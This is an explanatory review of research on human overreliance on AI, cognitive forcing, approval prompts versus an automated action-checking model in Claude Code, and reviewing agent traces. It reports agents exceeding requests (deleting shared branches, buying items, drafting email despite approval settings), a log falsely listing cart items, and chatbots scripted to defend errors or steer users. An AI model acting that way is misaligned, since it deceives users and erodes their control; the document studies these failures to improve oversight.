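All of these experiments measure reliance by people's final answers. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, also recorded what people did while they worked. They gave 77 people a chatbot based on GPT-4 and three tasks: ranking 15 items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarising a 700-word science article, and planning a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers planted errors in the chatbot's instructions, 11 in the article and 20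 in the travel advice, and told it to defend them if anyone objected. Software logged every click, scroll, keystroke and paste, then grouped similar stretches of activity. The researchers compared these groups with how much each person's final work reflected the errors.

Five patterns stood out:

- **Copying.** In the travel task, people who relied too much on the chatbot pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and left the text as it was. The more careful ones pasted one to three times and sometimes edited the result.
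- **Skipping the task text.** In the article and travel tasks, some people began by scrolling slowly through the task page before they turned to the chatbot. This never appeared in the groups with high overreliance.
- **Going back for every decision.** In the ranking task, heavy reliers looked at the chatbot's list, placed one item and looked again, switching windows three or four times in ten seconds. Others read the list once and then did the ranking themselves.
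- **Rough editing.** When summarising the article, heavy reliers moved quickly to a large area of the page and pasted a long block of text. Careful users made small changes to particular words.
- **Asking the chatbot again.** Some people paused over a doubtful ranking, then typed and retyped a question to the chatbot. They ended up accepting its answer.

The last pattern is the most troubling because these people had noticed that something might be wrong. One asked why salt tablets would be useful, and another objected that the moon has no air. A participant who argued with the chatbot reported that "it convinced me". They tried to check by asking the same chatbot that had made the error. Since the researchers had told the chatbot not to back down, the experiment can't show how often an ordinary chatbot would have corrected itself. It is safer to check with another source, as many of the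 people Anthropic interviewed said they did.

Some of the other signs are less informative than they look. A person who pastes a paragraph without editing it will keep any errors in it, so copying is partly the same thing as the outcome that Liu and colleagues were measuring. Someone who had read the paragraph carefully and found it correct would also paste it unedited. Each task had a 15-minute limit, which would push anyone towards shortcuts. Most of the patterns appeared in only one of the three tasks, and the pattern of asking again comes from nine people.

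Even so, such signs could be useful, because users are poor judges of their own work with AI. *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, from the Finnish research institute HIIT, describes two experiments with some 500 people in which those who used ChatGPT did better but overestimated how well they had done. Liu and colleagues propose that software respond to risky behaviour, for example by highlighting names and numbers as a user pastes them. They don't yet have enough data to build a reliable detector, and one that reacted to pasting alone would also interrupt people who had already checked.

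## Does making people stop and think reduce overreliance?

People who paste a chatbot's answer unedited, or settle a doubt by asking the same chatbot, do little thinking. Cognitive forcing adds friction meant to make them think before they accept an AI recommendation. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors work through checklists, take a "diagnostic time-out" or explicitly rule out an alternative before they make a diagnosis.

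An interface can make people stop and think in four main ways. It can ask for their own answer before showing the AI's, so that they have something to compare the advice with. It can delay the advice to give them time to form a view. It can show the advice only when they ask for it. Or it can have them state why the advice might be wrong.

### The meal experiment

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice and tested the first three forms. None of the designs they reported asked people to say why the AI might be wrong, although later papers sometimes cite the experiment as a test of this fourth form. They started from the theory that people think in two ways, one quick and automatic, the other slow and effortful. They suspected that people rarely think slowly about each recommendation, and instead follow the AI based on a general impression of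 how good it is. If so, an explanation can make the AI look more competent even when nobody examines it.

The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a low-carbohydrate substitute that tasted similar, each from a list of about ten options. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it suggested replacing the ingredient that had the second-most carbohydrates, even though that ingredient was actually low in carbohydrates.

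Some people worked without the AI. Others saw its suggestion at once, with estimates of how much carbohydrate each replacement would save and how similar it would taste. The forcing designs gave the same suggestion and estimates, but people had to click a button to see them, wait 30 seconds behind the message "AI is processing the image", or answer first and then decide whether to change their answer. Each person tried two designs and was scored on 12 meals in each.

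| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI to the wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Whole replacement right, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Whole replacement right when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Followed the AI's whole replacement when it was wrong | – | 30% | 26% |

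Forcing people to think lowered overreliance on the AI's choice of ingredient from 64% to 48%, and more than tripled the share of people who chose correctly when the AI was wrong. But people without AI did much better on the same meals, so forcing undid less than half of the harm from the bad advice. Overreliance for the whole replacement fell from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance. None of the three designs did detectably better than the others.

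Forcing also didn't raise accuracy across all the meals. It helped when the AI was wrong, so it must have lowered accuracy when the AI was right. The averages imply that, when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it. That five-point loss is a rough estimate and may be partly chance, but such losses matter more as the AI improves. If forcing gains 19 points on wrong advice and loses 5 points on right advice, it lowers total accuracy once the AI is right more than about 79% of the time. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, people would pick the right ingredient for about 65% of meals with forcing and 69% without it. Forcing might still be worthwhile if the errors it prevents are much more serious than the ones it adds.

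The paper reports that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The group comparisons support this only modestly. People found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, against 2.64), but the differences in trust (3.72 against 3.91) and in wanting to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78) could be due to chance. The claim depends more on a correlation between trusting or liking the system and doing worse when it was wrong. This may mean that people dislike designs that reduce overreliance, or that trusting people follow bad advice whatever the design.

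Buçinca and colleagues also measured "need for cognition", which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of completely right replacements from 2% to 11% among high scorers. Among low scorers, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. High scorers were already better at the task, so forcing may widen the gap between the two groups. But both groups gained about equally on the simpler task of picking the ingredient to replace, from 8% to 29% among high scorers and from 9% to 26% among low scorers.

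### What a delay costs the user

Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest interpreting this experiment with their own account of effort and benefit, in which forcing works by changing how much effort each choice takes. In the earlier example, which applied invented numbers to their mazes, the AI was right 80% of the time. On the hard maze, accepting its answer was worth 80 and solving the maze alone only 50, so the user accepted the answer.

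Now suppose the interface holds back the AI's answer for 40 seconds. Assume that a second of waiting costs the user as much as a second of work, and that the user can work on the maze while waiting:

- accepting the answer after the wait = 80 − 40 = 40
- solving the maze, starting during the wait = 50, as before

Solving the maze is now the better choice, and the share of right answers rises from 80% to 100%. The delay takes away most of the time that accepting would have saved, without making the maze any easier. It lowers the value of the user's best option from 80 to 50, which gives them good reason to resent the design even though it works. With the highlighted path in the same example, users also caught every error, but the value of their best option rose from 80 to 85.

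The calculation also shows how a delay can fail. Someone who spends the 40 seconds reading email loses very little by waiting, so accepting the answer is still their best choice.

### Mixed results since then

Many AI systems now write a plan before they start a longer job, which gives people a chance to catch a misunderstanding early. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether making people stop and think helps them review such plans. They had 214 people each review five plans and the resulting drafts, for jobs such as summarising a news article or reorganising the minutes of a council meeting. Three of the plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or some irrelevant steps.

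One group clicked "Proceed" after reading. A second had to choose a step and say what the AI had assumed in it. A third had to name the most important step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. A fourth did both. Everyone then wrote feedback on the work, and the researchers checked whether their feedback mentioned the error.

People who considered the AI's assumptions missed the fewest errors, and people who considered what might change missed the most. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from people who only clicked "Proceed". The paper's conclusion that the assumptions question reduced overreliance is therefore stronger than this comparison supports.

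A second analysis in the same paper, adjusted for differences between people and tasks, produced the opposite result. In it, the assumptions group's accuracy was 33%, compared with 52% for the group that clicked "Proceed". Plans with errors also looked easier to judge than plans without them, the reverse of the unadjusted results. Both reversals would make sense if the analysis had counted mistakes instead of correct judgments, but the paper presents the figures as accuracy. As published, the experiment doesn't settle whether either question works better than no question.

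Interviews with 12 other people suggest how the assumptions question could help. One person had skimmed a draft and didn't know how to start checking it. After reading the question, they went back to the plan and saw that the AI had assumed access to information missing from the task materials. But one participant called the same question "more annoying than helpful", and another said the what-if question "interrupted my thought process".

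Forcing did worse in a study of psychiatric emergencies by Vejandla, Ray and colleagues (2026). According to the summary in *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 373 people received biased AI recommendations for decisions about patients' risk of violence, and none of three forcing designs reduced the influence of that bias. The designs failed particularly with people who scored low on need for cognition, as one might expect from the meal experiment. The task may also have suited forcing poorly, because nothing in a patient's record can settle what the patient will do, whereas someone who thinks harder about a photograph of a meal can see that the AI has overlooked the rice.

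An earlier experiment on similar emergencies, *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, had more success without adding any steps. In it, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police. People made unbiased decisions on their own. When a biased AI recommended what to do, they chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the AI gave only a descriptive flag, with no recommendation, their choices stayed unbiased. The form of the AI's advice may therefore matter more than how long the interface makes people wait to see it.

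Another approach is to give people only part of the explanation, so that they have to work out the rest. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) tested this in two studies in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Everyone received a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial one or none. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with none, but Poonsiriwong and colleagues note that full ones reduced it further. This makes sense for tasks like these, because hiding part of the working makes an answer harder to check.

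In the *AI Watchdog* experiment, the added effort brought no clear benefit. The researchers, including Pattie Maes, who argued for software agents in 1997, tested an agent that monitors a user's conversation with a chatbot and warns when the chatbot seems to be manipulating them, for example by flattering them or favouring one brand. They had 150 people plan a trip and prepare a work presentation with a chatbot scripted to steer their choices, for instance towards a more expensive hotel with a lower rating.

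Without warnings, people followed the steered recommendations 71.7% of the time. A warning at the moment of manipulation lowered this to 53.7%. When the warning also required a written response, the rate was 63.0%, not significantly different from either of the others. The experiment shows that a simple warning can change what people do, even when they don't have to respond to it. With only 30 people in each group, it cannot show that requiring a response made the warning less effective. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments, set in a medical context, that also tested warnings instead of added steps.

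### Duolingo's false alarms

Most of these experiments used people recruited online for invented tasks, but Duolingo, the language-learning company, tested reviewers during their ordinary work. People take its English test at home, and the results can affect university admissions and visas. Software analyses the rhythm of their typing and raises an alert if they seem to be copying a text instead of composing one. A reviewer, called a proctor, then watches the recording and decides whether the test-taker cheated.

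Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee (2025), in *When Machines Mislead*, attached fake alerts to 170 past sessions in which neither the software nor the proctors had found any cheating. They then mixed these sessions into the proctors' normal work without telling the proctors, who rejected only 50% of the fake alerts. In the talk *Build AI Systems for Discernment, Not Approval*, Ortmann Lee (2026) said that the proctors consistently scored above 90% on the company's measures of accuracy. Like an acceptance rate, those scores gave little sign of the errors the proctors missed.

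Duolingo then rewrote its guidelines. The old ones listed irregular typing as a sign of copying, but the alert was already based on typing, so a proctor who also found the typing odd had little new evidence. The new guidelines dropped that sign, added the presence of an outside resource, and told proctors to uphold an alert only if they saw suspicious behaviour in the video. When Belzak and colleagues repeated the test with 170 other sessions a few months later, proctors rejected 71% of the fake alerts.

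The proctors also rejected more of the real alerts from the software, 13% compared with 9% before. This might mean that they let more cheats through, but the software makes mistakes too, so they may have been catching more of its false alarms. Suppose that 18% of the real alerts were false, that proctors rejected these as often as they rejected the planted ones, and that they never rejected a correct alert. The share of real alerts they rejected would then be:

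- under the old guidelines, 0.18 × 50% = 9%
- under the new guidelines, 0.18 × 71% = 12.8%

This matches the observed figures almost exactly, so the new guidelines may have done no harm. But the match doesn't prove this, because the same figures would appear if every real alert had been correct and proctors had become more reluctant to uphold any of them. The new rule could encourage that reluctance, since proctors need evidence to uphold an alert but not to reject one.

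The average also hid large differences between groups of test takers. Under the old guidelines, proctors rejected 68% of the fake alerts against American, Canadian and French test takers but only 18% of those against Chinese test takers. Under the new guidelines, they rejected 87% and 71%. For Indian test takers, the rate rose from 40% to 58%, which could be chance. Each group had between 15 and 30 people, so the figures are imprecise, but the gap between 68% and 18% was far too large to be chance. A rule about evidence may therefore have helped most where proctors had been most likely to believe the alert.

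All three researchers worked for Duolingo, which sells the test, and were reporting on the company's own reviewers. The two rounds took place about five months apart and used different sessions, so something else may have changed in between. Ortmann Lee points out that the company changed only the instructions and left the screen as it was. The result is therefore more relevant to telling people what evidence a decision needs than to building friction into an interface. It is still unusually useful, because the proctors were experienced, were doing real work and didn't know anyone was testing them.

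### Frictional AI and its users

Federico Cabitza, Chiara Natali and colleagues at the University of Milano-Bicocca have a wider programme called "frictional AI". They argue that designers should build some inefficiency into decision support, because people who receive a ready-made answer have little reason to use their own judgment. In their "judicial" design, the AI argues for competing answers and the expert decides between them, as a judge would. Palod and colleagues tested similar two-sided arguments, with promising but uncertain results.

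*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) objects that systems that use cognitive forcing, such as making people wait, still explain only the machine's recommendation. A doctor who uses the delay to think of a different diagnosis gets no help in assessing it. The paper proposes going further, with support that starts from the possible answers and helps people weigh them against each other.

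People who would rather not make the effort can often get around such designs. If the advice is hidden behind a button, they can click it immediately, and if they must answer first, they can enter a guess. Even people who do the work may resent it, and a company that keeps the features its users like will tend to remove the extra steps.

People also get used to interruptions. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research on computer security in which repeated warnings lost their effect, though changing how the warnings looked slowed the decline. People also ignored warnings more often when the warnings interrupted another task. *Who Does What?* mentions "alert fatigue" among doctors, and reports that forcing people to stop and think may make automation bias worse in some settings. If agents repeatedly ask for permission, users could easily start ignoring those requests too.

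Friction doesn't always fail in this way. In another security study that Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite, designs that temporarily blocked a risky action made people two to three times more likely to make an informed decision. But researchers know little about how long such effects last with AI. De Jong (2026) points out in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that they have mostly tested forcing within single sessions. In the meal experiment, people saw each design 13 times, including one practice meal. The study took about 15 minutes, so it doesn't show whether a 30-second wait would still make people think after a month.

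### Why some friction works

The more successful designs gave people evidence that could show the AI was wrong, or directed them to it. In the meal experiment, people could look at the plate. Duolingo's proctors could look for suspicious behaviour in a recording, and their new instructions were to rely on that instead of the typing. Full explanations beat partial ones in tasks where people could check the working. But in the psychiatric study, people had no way to find out what a patient would do. With a what-if question about a plan, people have to imagine consequences, which may not lead them to the missing step.

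This pattern fits Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help when people can use them to verify an answer. Time to think helps people who have the knowledge or evidence to find the mistake, but people with neither can't assess the answer and mostly just worry about it for longer.

However, this pattern is an interpretation of finished studies, which differ in much more than whether people could check the answer. Some measured accuracy, and others measured bias or compliance. Some used volunteers, and one used trained reviewers. Errors were also common. The AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals, and three of the five writing plans contained a mistake. A design that works when errors are this frequent may do little when they are rare. To test the explanation properly, researchers would have to keep the task and forcing design the same and vary only whether people had evidence they could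 check.

They would also need to know whether the friction made people think. Fischer and Schraffenberger, in *How to Measure Cognitive Engagement in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making?*, say there is no simple way to measure this and propose developing a questionnaire. People's own reports may not be enough. In the study of AI-written plans, participants who answered both questions rated them the most helpful for giving feedback but did not find significantly more errors than anyone else.

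A 30-second delay before the workbook opens probably wouldn't help the analyst with the wrong valuation, because she doesn't yet suspect the date. Asking her why the valuation might be wrong could lead her to question the growth forecast or the discount rate, both of which may be fine. Requiring her to look up the date the formula uses would expose the mistake but, like displaying the two dates side by side, would work only for an error that somebody had foreseen.

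## How much protection does an approval prompt give?

An approval prompt asks the user to allow or refuse one action before an agent takes it. Claude Code relied on these prompts by default until August 2026. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that in this mode, now called Manual, the agent can read the project's files freely, but the program stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The user can then accept the action, refuse it, or accept it and tell the program not to ask again.

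There were good reasons to start with approval prompts. A chatbot's bad answer does no harm until somebody acts on it, but an agent can delete a folder or upload a password by itself. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, point out that such effects may never appear in the finished code, so somebody who reviews only the code would miss them. A prompt also leaves the decision to the person who knows what the task was, and nobody has to list every dangerous command in advance.

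Other companies made the same choice. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June and found that four used frequent prompts at least some of the time. The exception was ChatGPT's agent mode, which worked in a remote browser and had no permission settings. It could open Gmail without asking, although ChatGPT's ordinary chat needed approval to do so.

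Approval prompts protect people from harmful actions but not from poor work. If the agent that valued the company had asked the analyst whether it could write to the workbook, she would have been right to say yes, even though one of its formulas discounted the cash flows to the wrong date.

### What users do with the prompts

Many people admit that they don't read the prompts closely. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. About 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee thought the prompts defeated the point of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

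About half of the 203 developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, but 61% of this group still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The figure for the other developers was 67%, a difference that could be due to chance. Knowing the risks didn't seem to help. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who hadn't (70% against 43%), even after the researchers accounted for how much each person used agents.

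In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% the company had reported in March. Many users also avoided prompts altogether. By June, 49.5% of active terminal users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off.

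The 97% acceptance rate, like other acceptance rates, is a poor measure of how carefully people check, because most prompts concern routine commands that a careful user would also approve. To find out whether people notice danger, testers have to plant examples of it, as Duolingo did with its fake alerts.

### One planted command

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run that command, because only the text had changed.

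The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands. Anthropic also tested its automated check, a second AI model that reviews an agent's actions before they run, on the same commands, and it stopped 89%. The company published the totals and the number of commands stopped only by the person or only by the check. The other figures were calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
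|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the check would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6%), about half a percentage point more than the check alone. The testers didn't make up for the check's weaknesses, since they refused only 5% of the commands it missed, compared with 15% of those it caught.

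The testers also got worse during a session, stopping about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's results stayed the same. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the moment for each tester at random. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the rest, for instance by clicking faster.

Still, older research would predict a decline. A decline fits Bainbridge's point about vigilance and the findings on repeated security warnings and on alert fatigue among doctors. Salerno and colleagues also cite studies in which people paid limited attention to the permissions that Android apps requested.

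### Would real users do better?

The testers worked outside their own projects, so they had nothing to lose. Some may have recognised a destructive command but reasonably assumed it could destroy nothing of value. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82% of practitioners said they were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 31% said they checked requests more carefully at work than on personal projects. A developer whose own database is at risk might therefore do better than 13.6%. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. Real users would have to be more than six times as good as the testers to match the check, so the setting alone probably doesn't explain the gap.

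Each tester saw only one planted command, so the trial can't show how much people differ in their ability to catch dangerous commands. One tester in seven may have been careful enough to catch nearly all of them, or everyone may have had about a one-in-seven chance of catching each one. If some people are reliably careful, they might lose protection by handing their approvals to the check, even though the average user gains.

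Anthropic also did not report how many harmless commands the check would have blocked during the trial. This matters because a check that blocked everything would have stopped all the dangerous commands too. Earlier tests suggest that this check is more selective. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that it had blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from the company's own staff.

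In the same tests, however, the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had taken a dangerous action that went further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who read the prompt could have corrected that mistake, because people usually know what they meant.

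Anthropic concluded in March that the check was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" where mistakes could do serious damage. This is consistent with the August trial, which compared the check with how people typically respond to prompts. The check may still give less protection to someone who reads every request, but the trial suggests few people keep doing so through a long session.

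### The comparison of real sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check.

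These are shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions, so they can't show which mode was safer overall. Suppose the safety systems flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 automatic ones. Serious unrequested harm would then have turned up in 6.3 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 10,000 automatic ones, which reverses the order. The real flagging rates may be very different, but the comparison depends on them.

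Users also chose the mode themselves, and they may keep manual approval for their most delicate work, where a mistake does more damage. That would make manual approval look worse than it is. But an agent that works unattended for hours takes more actions and has more chances to do harm, which could make manual approval look better than it is. A model that grades the sessions might also miss the same kinds of harm as the model that checks the actions. The trial with planted commands is much better evidence, because the testers and the check judged the same commands.

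Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answer. A companion article, *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), describes human approval as a bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. According to the August announcement, business customers who use the automated check complete about 25% more pull requests (sets of proposed code changes) than those who don't. These customers chose the feature too, so the check may not have caused the whole difference. This commercial interest gives the company a reason to compare its check with the existing prompts and little reason to look for a better prompt, though it doesn't make the trial's counts wrong.

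### Automatic checking becomes the default

Anthropic introduced the automated check in March as an optional mode. Its *Auto mode for Claude Code* presented the check as a safer choice for developers who had been switching off permission checks altogether. On 14 August it became the default in Claude Code for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user had already chosen another default. Claude now takes most actions without asking the user. When the check blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval.

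On 22 October Anthropic announced that, from the following week, automatic checking would be the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on those plans. Its documentation now lists automatic checking as the starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code, and suggests Manual mode for sensitive work and unfamiliar code. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That advice makes sense only if people review such changes more carefully than the testers reviewed their prompts.

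The published data cover only Claude Code, so they are weaker support for the October change. Someone who can't judge a shell command may easily judge whether an assistant should send an email. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this kind of decision with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the request.

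That is far better than 13.6%, though the two figures aren't directly comparable. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, there were only 18 of them, and more than a third concerned something the user hadn't requested. Some of the unrequested actions were fairly harmless. Of the 34 people in this group, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 12 let it permanently delete an old timesheet. So people are not bad at every kind of approval, and results from shell commands may not apply to email.

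Michael and Roesner object that companies make users choose between answering a stream of prompts and handing the decisions to a model whose workings they can't see and can barely adjust. Users may sometimes not know which they have. When Michael and Roesner set Claude's chatbot to "Needs approval", it still created an email draft without asking. It explained that it had inferred permission from the request, and they found no way to prevent this except by revoking access to the tool. They warn that prompts can give the "appearance of control" while users' real control shrinks.

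### Fewer questions or better ones

Some people conclude from Anthropic's data that products should stop asking users for routine approvals, because a check that stops 89% of dangerous commands protects users better than a prompt they click through. Users would instead set limits beforehand and review the finished work. Others conclude that the prompts failed because they were frequent and badly designed, and that products should ask fewer and better questions.

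The trial supports the first conclusion for existing prompts. It can't rule out the second, because Anthropic didn't test a redesigned prompt. Existing prompts could be much better. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. In 80, the agent's actions went through automatically, often because users had turned off the prompts to avoid answering hundreds per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain anything, so even an attentive user can't tell what they are approving.

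Design can make some difference. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Are You Sure?* that 25% of people sensed a problem with a manipulated agent when an alert interrupted them, compared with 8.6% of those who saw only a static notice. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of code changes were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets. These developers may just be more careful, but a comparison also gives them something specific to check.

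The best evidence for asking users better questions comes from Claude Code, which can present a plan for approval before it starts work. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. A plan describes the proposed work in words the user can compare with what they wanted, whereas a command shows one small step without the reason for it and often takes technical knowledge to understand.

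This fits what developers say they look out for. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% said they had stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, which was the most common reason. Only 34% said they had stepped in because it was about to run a risky command. 65% said an agent should pause for changes to critical or security-sensitive code, and 57% said it should pause for ambiguous instructions.

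But the gap between 39% and 3% has other possible explanations:

- Plans may need changing more often than commands do. If nearly all commands are harmless, a 3% rejection rate could be about right.
- Rejecting a plan is often a way of editing it. The user may like most of it and want one step done differently, which is not the same as spotting a danger.
- Plans are probably much rarer than permission prompts, so users have less chance to tire of them.
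- People who ask for a plan may be more careful than average, or may have a harder task.
- After approving a plan, users have less reason to refuse the commands that carry it out.

The rejection rate also does not show that people reject the right plans. In the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, people reviewed plans with planted errors, and extra questions about the plan did not clearly help them find more of the errors.

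Asking fewer questions may not be enough by itself. In Yan's experiment, a second group used a model that let eight harmless actions through and asked about the other ten, including all seven that went beyond the task. This group blocked 53.9% of the extra actions, no better than the group that was asked about every action. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but mostly said yes when the assistant asked, and blocked only about 40% of the extra actions. People in all three groups reported feeling in control.

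The experiment was too short to show whether fewer prompts prevent fatigue. But it does show that a prompt can fail even when it is rare, in plain language and about something the user understands. Many of the extra actions looked helpful, and the prompts didn't indicate that nobody had requested these actions.

An approval prompt might give more protection if it raised a question that only the user could answer. In one incident in Anthropic's log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work on a program. The agent found matching branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. If a prompt showed just the delete command, the user would need to understand the command to notice the problem. A better prompt would state that the branches were on the shared server, which the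 user had not mentioned, so that the user could confirm whether they meant those branches.

An automatic check could handle routine commands and ask the user such a question when it was unsure what they had authorised, which is where it made most of its mistakes in March. It would still miss cases in which it was wrongly confident that the user had agreed. Researchers could test whether people answer these questions better than the old prompts by planting the same dangerous deletion in a plan, in an ordinary command prompt and in a plain question about what the user meant, then counting how many people stop it in each case.

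## Can people check an agent's work from the record it leaves?

An approval prompt lets a user check one action before it happens. After an agent has finished, the user can review its trace, a record of its plans, actions and reasoning. For an agent that uses the web, the trace may include the original plan, a line of text for each click or search, the reason for each action, summaries of groups of actions, links to sources and screenshots of the pages the agent visited.

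Traces get long quickly. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes how researchers asked Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, which two US cities where presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to find the answer, and few people would read that much to confirm two place names.

A summary is quicker to read, but it may leave out the step that went wrong. "Calculated the present value of the cash flows" would be a true summary of what the agent did in the valuation workbook, but the analyst would learn nothing about the date from it. The full trace might not help her much either. Because the agent never carried the value forward to July, the trace would have no entry for that step, and she would have to notice that it was missing.

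### What people missed in a full trace

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three small studies of this problem. They used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research interface for an agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files. Users can edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and approve important actions. The trace describes every action in text, and clicking an action shows the matching screenshot.

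In the first study, 12 employees of a large technology firm, all familiar with agents, ran three tasks at the same time. They had the agent put a Hawaiian pizza in an online shopping cart, list every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Among the attempts that didn't run out of time or hit technical faults, the person and the agent together got the pizza task wrong in one of nine, the recipe task in five of ten, and the aquarium task in ten of twelve.

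The pizza error came from a false entry in the log. One participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order, and the log listed three items as added. The participant believed it, but the cart held only two. As with the automatic email reply that stayed on, the participant needed to look at the result itself.

The aquarium errors were harder to see. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the price for a child, so it estimated one. Three people noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price. Only two people noticed this, one because Magentic-UI raised it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

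Participants found the text and screenshots long and repetitive, especially when they came back to a task after doing something else. Some noticed a warning sign and carried on anyway. One saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and remarked that this defeated the point, but said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

### Three shorter versions

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three summaries of the trace by hand. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The citation design was a short written account of the answer and how the agent reached it, with phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. The specification listed what had to be true for the answer to be right, such as a train search being set to Friday, rather than the order of events. It also listed the assumptions the agent had made, such as a museum membership not needing to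 cover guests.

Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged whether finished answers were correct. They saw two wrong answers and one right answer with each design, and could always open the full trace.

| Design | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
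| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

People did best with the specification but took the longest, partly because they went to the full trace more often to see how the agent had worked. The comparison is rough because each design had its own tasks, and the specification's may have been easier. Its lead over the flowchart on wrong answers was also only six judgments out of 23.

People who accepted wrong answers most often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". A flowchart makes this mistake easy, because an agent can visit the right sites in a sensible order and still misread a price on one of them. Another participant pointed out that links and screenshots show only the path the agent chose, so a reader won't see a better source that it never opened.

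### Faster and more confident, but no better at catching errors

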